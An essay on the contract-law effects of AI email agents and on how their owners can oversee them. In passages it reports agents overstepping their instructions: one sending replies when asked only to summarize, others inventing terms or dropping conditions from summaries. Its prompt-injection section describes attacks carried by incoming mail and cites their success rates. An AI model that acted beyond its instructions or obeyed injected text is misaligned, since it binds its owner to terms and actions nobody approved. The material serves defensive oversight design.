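The drafters were thinking of simpler programs. In their official comments, they give the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low, and they treat the order as the act of the person who set up the computer. They also anticipated programs that could learn, and suggested that courts could extend the definition of an electronic agent to include them. A language model that answers email without review fits the definition fairly well.

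Under Section 15, a message generally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no person knows it has arrived. The supplier therefore can't avoid an acceptance by showing that only his software opened it.

Section 10's rules on errors mostly help people who deal with programs. If the buyer types 4,000 instead of 400 while ordering from the supplier's agent, she can undo the error if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also tell the supplier promptly, follow his reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and not have benefited from it.

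This special protection is for an error "made by the individual", so it doesn't cover an owner whose own software made the error. If the buyer's agent sends replies itself and turns 400 into 4,000, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The case is less certain if the agent only drafted the reply and she clicked "send". She might argue that she made an error herself by failing to notice the wrong number. The supplier could answer that reading the draft was her chance to correct it, although the statutory test is whether *his* agent gave her such a chance.

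The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an agent's actions are attributable to a person, and a court would have to decide that in a dispute about an agent that exceeded its instructions.

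### The international texts

Article 12 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in contracts has a similar rule for business contracts between parties in different countries. Under it, a contract between two automated systems is not invalid on the "sole ground" that no person reviewed each action or the result. Article 14 lets people withdraw some input errors, much as section 10 does in the United States. Singapore has joined the convention, but the United Kingdom and the United States have not, according to UNCITRAL's status table (2026). Some other countries have put its main rules into their own law without joining.

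UNCITRAL's 2024 model law goes further by expressly including systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 repeats the rule that a contract can be valid without human review. Article 7 attributes a system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

UNCITRAL's guide lists several factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The company that provides the software is therefore not automatically a party to the contract. If Muse ordered goods for the buyer, the order would normally be hers, not Meta's. She might have a separate claim against Meta, but the model law doesn't cover such claims.

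An unexpected result doesn't by itself defeat attribution. A country can, however, adopt an optional rule, Article 8, that stops the other side from relying on the result. Two things must be true:

1. The owner could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it.

Suppose the buyer's agent orders 4,000 units at £12 each, when she has bought 400 every spring for six years. She has a good case on the second condition, because the supplier's records show that the order is unusual. Her case on the first is less certain, because if most users know that language models sometimes get numbers wrong, the supplier could argue that she should have expected the error. The guide says the answer depends on the circumstances, such as the type of transaction and the parties' past practice.

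Article 8 would help the supplier less if his agent changed "should manage 14 March" to "will deliver by 14 March", because the buyer would have no reason to suspect that the supplier didn't mean the promise.

The countries that negotiated the model law disagreed about whether they needed Article 8. Some thought existing law was enough and a special rule could interfere with it, while others thought the rule would be useful. A more general objection is that Article 8 could give the same strange order different legal consequences depending on whether a person or a program wrote it, which UNCITRAL usually tries to avoid.

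Adoption of the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) has barely begun. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries in a resolution passed without a vote. But UNCITRAL's table of 1 September 2026 has no column for it, though several earlier model laws each have one. The table may be out of date, so this doesn't prove that no country has enacted the law.

In May 2026, Mauritius published an act that recognizes contracts "formed through automated message systems", the term used in the 2005 convention (Government Gazette of Mauritius, 2026). The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, has a 2025 model law on digital trade meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules in 2025 for consumers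 who use digital assistants. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are also drafting terms that businesses could put in their own contracts (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), but the institute has not yet approved the draft.

### Two programs and an absurd price

*Quoine v B2C2* shows how a court can treat a mistake when no person took part in the final transaction. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price. The fallback was about 250 times the market price in April 2017, which was about 0.04 bitcoin.

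Quoine then failed to update some of its systems, and the program that brought in outside prices stopped creating new orders. As orders ran out, Quoine's software treated some customers who had borrowed to trade as though they could no longer cover their loans. It placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

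B2C2 won. The majority held that the two programs had formed contracts, even though neither side knew about the trades or their terms in advance, and then considered whether a mistake had undone those contracts. At common law, one side's mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. Singapore law also lets a court set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably, but English courts have doubted that they have this power.

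The customers had believed they would trade near the market price. The majority saw this as a mistaken assumption about how the exchange would work, not a mistake about a term. Likewise, if the buyer's agent wrongly tells her that she has run out of stock and she orders 400 more, her mistake is about her reasons for buying, and the order stands. If the agent writes 4,000 instead of 400, the mistake is about a term.

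Even if the customers' mistake had been of the right kind, somebody at B2C2 would still have had to know about it. The programs did what their code required, so the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. It asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken person would accept it, and intending to take advantage. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The court was also willing to consider anything he learned later, up to the time of the trades, but he found out about Quoine's problems only after the trades.

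One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognized a fundamental error at once. Such a trader fairly clearly would have, because the price was 250 times the market price.

### Whether that reasoning fits a language model

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. A judge can trace such a program's price to the instruction that produced it and ask why somebody wrote it. No line of code explains why a language model agreed to £12, and the engineers who trained the model did not know about the supplier.

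The closest equivalent to the programmer is probably the owner who gave the agent its instructions. Suppose the supplier tells his agent, "If a buyer gets a decimal point wrong, accept before they notice". He doesn't know who will make the mistake, but he expects that kind of mistake and plans to exploit it. The reasoning in *Quoine* would apply well to him.

Counting only a person's own knowledge works badly if his instructions to his agent were innocent. Suppose the buyer's agent offers £120 a unit instead of £12, and the supplier's agent notes in its log that this is probably an error but accepts anyway while the supplier is asleep. Under this rule, the supplier learned about the mistake too late for it to matter, so he is better off than if he had read the email himself. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two critics whom the court quoted, had worried that automation could make people immune from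 the law of mistake in this way. The majority responded by looking at the programmer's knowledge, but that helps only if somebody planned for the mistake.

A court could treat what the agent wrote in its log as the supplier's knowledge. This would fit the idea that the agent's messages are his messages, but it would also attribute a state of mind to a tool that supposedly has none. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left it to judges. Mance's test seems to fit email better, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have recognized and doesn't require a court to attribute a mind to the software. But under that test courts would review more automated deals after the event, so people could rely on them less.

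The setting also differed because B2C2 and the other traders had joined an exchange whose rules made completed trades irreversible, and they had given up any final check of the terms. Two firms that use email agents have usually agreed to neither condition, and one may not know that the other uses an agent.

### The supplier example in three versions

*Both people approve their emails.* Suppose the thread follows the earlier example of altered terms. The buyer's email asks for 30 days to pay, a term her agent invented, and the supplier's reply offers £12 "for payment within 10 days" and promises delivery by 14 March. The summary the buyer gets omits the 10 days. She types "yes" and approves an email that says "Perfect, please go ahead".

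The buyer and the supplier probably have a contract on the terms of his email. She has to pay within 10 days, though she never saw that condition, and he has to deliver by 14 March, though he only said he should manage it. She could escape only by showing that he knew she had misunderstood. He had no reason to think she had, because buyers often ask for 30 days and settle for less.

The contract still has gaps. The email doesn't state a price for late payment or when the ten days begin. If payment is late, the supplier may be able to claim interest but would have trouble claiming £13 a unit. A court would look at the firms' earlier orders and at normal practice in the trade before deciding that the agreement was too unclear to enforce. Courts occasionally do decide this, as in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864). Two merchants had agreed on cotton from a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships with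 that name were sailing from Bombay, and the buyer did not have to accept cotton from the one he hadn't meant.

Suppose a buyer approves her own emails, but the supplier's agent replies without his review. He has told the agent to accept no less than £11.40 per unit, but it offers £10.40 and the buyer accepts. The supplier is probably bound, and loses £400 on 400 units compared with his minimum, because the buyer had no reason to think £10.40 was a mistake. If the agent had offered £1.04, she should have suspected a mistake, and he would have a much better chance of getting out of the contract.

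If the buyer herself had typed the wrong quantity, section 10 might help her in most American states, but the supplier has no matching protection because his software made the mistake.

*Agents write the emails on both sides, and their terms don't match.* The supplier's agent offers £12 with payment within 10 days. The buyer's agent replies, "Great, confirmed at £12 on our usual 30-day terms". Both agents record a deal and stop writing. The supplier's warehouse later ships the goods.

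A contract can probably form in England or the United States without human review, but the mismatch leads to different results. The table assumes that both firms are in the same country, except in the row for the UN convention on the international sale of goods, which the United States has joined and the United Kingdom has not.

| Law | Before the goods ship | After the buyer accepts the goods | Likely time for payment |
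|---|---|---|---|
| England | No contract; the reply is a new offer | Contract | 30 days |
| UN sales convention | No contract; payment terms are a material change | Contract | 30 days |
| Most American states | Possibly a contract already | Contract | On delivery |

In England, the side that sent the last set of terms often wins, because the other side accepts them by going ahead. American sales law can treat the reply as an acceptance even though its terms differ. In most states the conflicting terms then cancel each other out, and a default rule requires payment when the buyer receives the goods, which neither agent had proposed. The American result is less certain than the others, because the supplier could argue that it offered £12 only for quick payment.

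If the buyer's agent had replied with just "Great, we look forward to delivery on 14 March", the mismatch would appear only in the agents' records. A court would probably find that the buyer's agent had accepted the supplier's offer, including payment within 10 days.

Countries also differ on mistakes. In Germany, a person who said something they didn't mean can often cancel it if they act promptly, even if the other side didn't know it was a mistake. They must then compensate the other side for what it lost by relying on the statement. This rule could work quite well for an agent's mistake, because the supplier would recover the cost of preparing 4,000 units but couldn't make the buyer pay for all of them. The rule covers a wrong number more clearly than a language model's badly judged concession.

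Most disagreements of this size would never reach a judge. A £4,800 order isn't worth much legal expense, and if neither firm has shipped or paid anything, they can agree to cancel.

### Assurances and appointments

An agent can also create trouble for its owner without making a contract, by giving someone false information. The best-known example is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from a British Columbia tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

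Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. A tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and said the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

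The decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline had provided no information about what kind of software it used, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of software. It would apply easily to a supplier's email agent that told a customer the goods were safe to use outdoors. If the customer then bought them, the assurance might also become a term of the contract.

A person who claims compensation for a false statement normally has to show that they relied on it. Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself, but in a two-agent thread, the buyer's agent might read the assurance and place the order without her seeing either. It's uncertain whether she has then relied on anything. She should probably be treated as having relied on the assurance through her agent. If the agent's emails count as hers when it accepts an offer, it would be odd to ignore what it read when it decided to accept.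 I know of no settled rule on this in any of the countries discussed here.

A promise can also have legal effect without a contract. Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "We will certainly reorder in June, so please stock up", and the supplier does. American courts sometimes enforce such a promise if the supplier reasonably relied on it and it would be unjust not to. English courts mostly allow this kind of argument only as a defense, so the supplier would find it harder to recover his costs there.

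An appointment usually isn't binding, because neither side means to make a legal commitment. If two agents arrange a meeting for Tuesday and the supplier doesn't come, the buyer normally has no claim. But a booking with a cancellation fee can be a contract in its own right. An agent that accepts a free half-hour call and a £90 consultation in the same sentence may have legally committed its owner only to the consultation.

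## Where a person should read before the agents go on

An approval gate can stop a mistake only if the person approving can see it. The buyer could catch the invented 30-day payment terms in her draft, but she approves the draft before the supplier's agent writes the summary that leaves out the extra week. When the supplier reads that summary, nothing in it looks wrong.

Approving his agent's reply doesn't help the supplier unless the screen also shows the email it answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, a guide by Perera from the mailbox company AgentMail, gives sample code for an agent that holds riskier replies for a person to approve. The list of waiting replies shows the recipient, the subject, the reason for the wait and the first 160 characters of the draft, but not the incoming email. A greeting and a sentence of thanks could fill those 160 characters, so the supplier might approve a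 reply without seeing the price.

Each person may also read less carefully because they expect the other to check. Two people who each find 70 percent of the errors in a document, working independently, will together find 91 percent (1 − 0.3²). People who know someone else is checking are rarely that independent. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. In Cymek's own experiment with images, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks also searched for less time, though pairs still found more than people working alone.

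If the buyer checks her agent's draft and the supplier reads his agent's summary, they don't get even that benefit, because only he can catch an error in the summary. The email itself is the only text that both of them can read.

### How many mistakes people catch

The closest evidence on checking drafts comes from doctors who answer patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates, and 75 percent of the doctors considered AI drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. They had the patient's message as well as the draft,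 so a supplier who has only a summary would probably catch fewer errors.

People may pay less attention to each request as they approve more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming tool approve 97 percent of permission requests, though most requests are probably harmless. In Hyrax's account of the company's data, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these data to justify making automated review the default. A programming session can also produce far more requests than a morning's email.

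The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the tool proposed. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, but people may also read them more carefully. If they do, the buyer would read one request to approve the final terms more carefully than ten requests to approve emails.

Letting owners write their own permission rules doesn't necessarily help them catch actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action took about 8 seconds over each and approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved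 67 percent of the unrequested actions that came up for a decision.

Some of those actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. The groups also aren't strictly comparable, because Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group later. Even so, a buyer who tells her agent "ask me about payment terms" may have to decide when she is busy, whereas "never accept less than 30 days" settles the matter in advance.

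### Four arrangements and five faults

The table assumes that people read their own drafts carefully but see only summaries of incoming mail. "Stops" means a person at a gate can prevent the fault, "delays" means the fault can continue but must wait for someone, and "misses" means nobody at a gate would see it.

| Fault | One person approves a draft, another reads a summary | Both approve their drafts | Automatic sending at one end | Automatic sending at both ends |
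|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Stops | Stops | Delays | Misses |
| Inflation | Delays | Delays | Delays at one end | Misses |
| Lost condition | Stops in the draft, misses in the summary | Stops in drafts, misses in summaries | Stops in one side's drafts, misses elsewhere | Misses |
| Unwanted commitment | Stops | Stops terms in the draft, misses terms a summary left out | The same at one end, misses at the other | Misses |
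| Hostile text | Misses | Stops an unwanted email, misses a false summary | Stops an unwanted email from one end | Misses |

If only the supplier's agent sends emails automatically, the buyer can refuse to answer, but the supplier's agent may keep sending reminders. Having a person check drafts before they are sent slows the growth in email length because people cut some of the text, though the San Diego physicians' replies still got about 18 percent longer.

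A gate can miss a commitment like the buyer's "please go ahead," which may bind her to a payment condition that her summary left out.

### Hostile text in incoming mail

Prompt injection, which one agent used in the negotiation competition, can also spread through an email thread. If an agent's reply repeats hostile instructions, the other agent reads them too, and two people who see only summaries may never learn about them. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that such instructions cause harm only if several steps follow, such as the agent retrieving the email and then using a tool with the right details. A person who refuses to send the resulting email can therefore stop the attack even after the agent has acted on the instructions.

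Measured attack success rates vary widely. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), attacks from a public email challenge worked on GPT-5 mini 2.83 percent of the time. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models connected to workplace services such as Gmail and found rates from 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. It included only cases that had already worked at least partly on Claude Haiku 4.5, so those rates are upper limits. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), Wu, Nan and colleagues eventually succeeded against all 63 real email applications they tried. These figures come from deliberate attacks and don't measure how often an ordinary mailbox receives such an email.

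An agent can overstep its instructions even when the text it reads isn't hostile. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a test of an assistant based on Llama 3.3, an older model. The assistant was able to send email but was asked only to read it, for example to summarize it. It still sent a reply in 50 percent of cases when the incoming email contained an ordinary request, and in 54 percent when the email claimed that the assistant had permission. A version of the model with extra training against prompt injection replied more often, in 85 and 88 percent of cases.

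The simplest safeguard for a summarizing agent is to give it no way to send email. AgentMail's access keys, for example, can let a program create drafts without letting it send them. The agent could still write a false summary, so the owner can't rely on this restriction alone.

Filters can help, but their results vary. Dingeto and Leeney's own filter cut the success rate of previously successful attacks from about 87 to 11 percent and blocked none of 110 ordinary items. A different filter in *AutoDojo* (2026) stopped every standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the agent then completed only 54.4 percent of legitimate tasks, down from 89.5 percent. Wu and colleagues found that most general defenses were ineffective against their attacks, but that a step that checked the actual state of the mailbox worked.

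An agent's standing instructions also matter a great deal. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports that, in 220,000 tests with synthetic emails, GPT-4o mini let through under 1 percent of phishing emails when told to put security first and 97 percent when told to be efficient. Instructions built around specific warning signs caught up to 93.7 percent of phishing but wrongly blocked 3.8 percent of genuine mail. At that rate, somebody who gets 170 genuine emails a week would lose about six. The real number could be higher, because nearly all the genuine emails in the test linked only to the sender's own domain.

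Owners can reduce the risk with almost no effort by asking for something specific. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user had left the most to the agent's judgment and 13.9 percent when the user had specified everything. Two of the five attack types in *AgentRedBench* almost never worked, because the user had set an explicit limit, such as changing only one field. The buyer is therefore probably safer asking the agent to "answer the supplier's delivery questions in this thread" than to "handle my mail".

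No fixed rule can remove the problem completely, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. An agent will sometimes pay fraudulent requests if it believes such claims and refuse genuine ones if it ignores them. Somebody has to look beyond the email to find out whether the approval exists.

### Money, dates, obligations and new correspondents

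The two vendors give similar advice about when to involve a person. In a guide, Nylas recommends automatic sending only for routine mail such as order confirmations and scheduling, and says a person should review anything that commits a company to money, contracts or legal positions. Perera also recommends review for unknown correspondents, sensitive account information and conflicting facts about a customer. Both companies sell the tools they describe, and no independent study seems to have tested either company's advice.

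Their sample programs enforce the advice unevenly. The Nylas program checks an off switch, the recipient and the number of recent emails, but not the content of the reply. Perera's program does take content into account, but relies on the model to flag its own risky replies. If the model failed to flag "£12 for payment within 10 days" and the buyer was a known contact, the program would send the offer without review.

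An ordinary program could hold any email that contains a currency sign, a date, a number of days or an address new to the thread. It would miss phrases like "usual terms apply", and it would catch every email in the supplier example, along with many newsletters. At the reading speed measured in the Microsoft trial, reading 26 extra emails a week in full would use up the half hour that regular Copilot users saved. The rule is therefore practical if it applies only when an agent is about to answer or accept something.

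Whether a particular email deserves the time depends on four numbers. Let p be the chance that the agent has made a mistake, d the chance that a reader notices it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Reading a 220-word email costs about 37p of the buyer's time. Suppose she catches half of all mistakes when she reads. If a mistake in the payment terms makes her pay 20 days early, at a cost of £24, reading is worthwhile when the agent gets the terms wrong more than about 3 percent of the time. If the mistake is a badly timed call that wastes £2 of her time, reading is worthwhile only when the agent gets the timing wrong more than about 37 percent of the time.

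Requiring a person to review every draft can use up the time that drafting was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. According to C4TBH's summary, fixing an AI draft could take longer than writing the reply from scratch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 clinicians at a New York health system used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. The software had drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no answer. An email agent that drafts only when its owner asks would avoid most of that waste.

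### One list of terms for both people

Before either agent accepts, each could write the terms in a fixed list and send it to the other. An ordinary program would compare the lists and hold the thread if any line differed. If the supplier's list had payment within 10 days and the buyer's had 30, the program would find the difference before anything shipped. If the lists matched, both people would read the same few lines.

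*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available test of a similar idea, though it didn't involve email negotiation. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the full invoice records. The volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the forbidden requests when they saw only a short description of the action, and 24.2 percent when the screen also quoted the user's original limits, gave the exact action and stated its combined effect.

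Much of that improvement came from having the facts. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 32.5 percent, and the difference between the log and the better-organized screen could be due to chance. People with the better-organized screen also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 percent compared with 91.7. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Real agents also presumably break their instructions in far fewer than half their requests.

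The better screen took a median of 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as the short description. At £24 an hour, that time costs 22p. If the buyer caught three-quarters of the mistakes, as the volunteers did, the screen would pay for itself if about one order in 80 contained a £24 mistake.

The lists can match and still be wrong if both agents dropped the buyer's extra week, so she should compare the list with her own note as well as with the supplier's version. The agents also need to end the exchange once the lists match, or they may start sending each other thank-you messages.

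### Reply addresses and handovers

In Perera's sample program, the model proposes a recipient for each reply, but the program uses the sender's address from the incoming email instead. This rule adds no reading time, and it prevents text in a message from diverting the reply to somebody else. Attacks that changed the recipient were among the types that often worked in *AgentRedBench*, but Dingeto and Leeney tested a filter against them, not this rule.

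A fixed address doesn't help if the original sender is the attacker or has forged the From line. It also gets in the way when the supplier legitimately asks for invoices to go to his accounts department. The buyer's agent could hold any change of address until she confirms it by calling a number she already has.

Reply limits return a long thread to a person, but the right number depends on how often agents make mistakes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the choice as a balance between the time spent reviewing each step and the time spent finding and redoing faulty work later. In a simplified version, let a be the time it takes the buyer to get back into the thread, e the chance of an error in each message, and w the time needed to redo each message after an error. If errors fall on average halfway between checks, the cheapest interval is about

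k = √(2a / (e × w))

If a is one minute and w is two minutes, k is 10 messages when 1 percent of messages contain an error, and between 4 and 5 when 5 percent do. Nylas' limit of ten replies per thread would therefore suit an agent with an error rate of about 1 percent. Some models may need a lower limit, since the simulated sales agents began to take on the other side's role after about seven turns. The formula also assumes that the buyer can correct an error afterward, which may not be possible after an acceptance, so she should still check before one, however few messages the agents have exchanged.

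At a handover, ten emails of 220 words take about nine minutes to read. A summary takes a few seconds but may leave out the condition that caused the problem. The buyer could reasonably read only the emails that mention price, dates or payment.

### Trial runs before automatic sending

Nylas recommends having the agent only write drafts for at least 14 days and comparing at least 100 of its decisions with what a person would have approved. One wrong reply in those two weeks means the agent isn't ready. This is probably stricter than most people would be, but a perfect record on 100 messages is still weak evidence. An agent that gets 3 percent of replies wrong has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 100. At the guide's suggested limit of 200 emails a day, that agent could send six wrong replies daily. Nylas suggests starting at five an hour, which at least gives someone time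 to notice mistakes.

Perera would let an agent send a category of reply by itself only after reviewers have consistently approved such replies without changes. That pattern could mean that the agent is good, or that the reviewers have stopped reading. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a review and survey study, notes that people tend to miss more failures when a system is highly reliable. To deal with this in airport screening, X-ray software occasionally inserts a fake threat into the picture of a bag, as Cymek mentions. The supplier could similarly add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue, with software that blocks them if anyone approves them. If his staff approved a planted draft offering 400 units at £1.20, he would know that their approvals were weak evidence that the agent was good.
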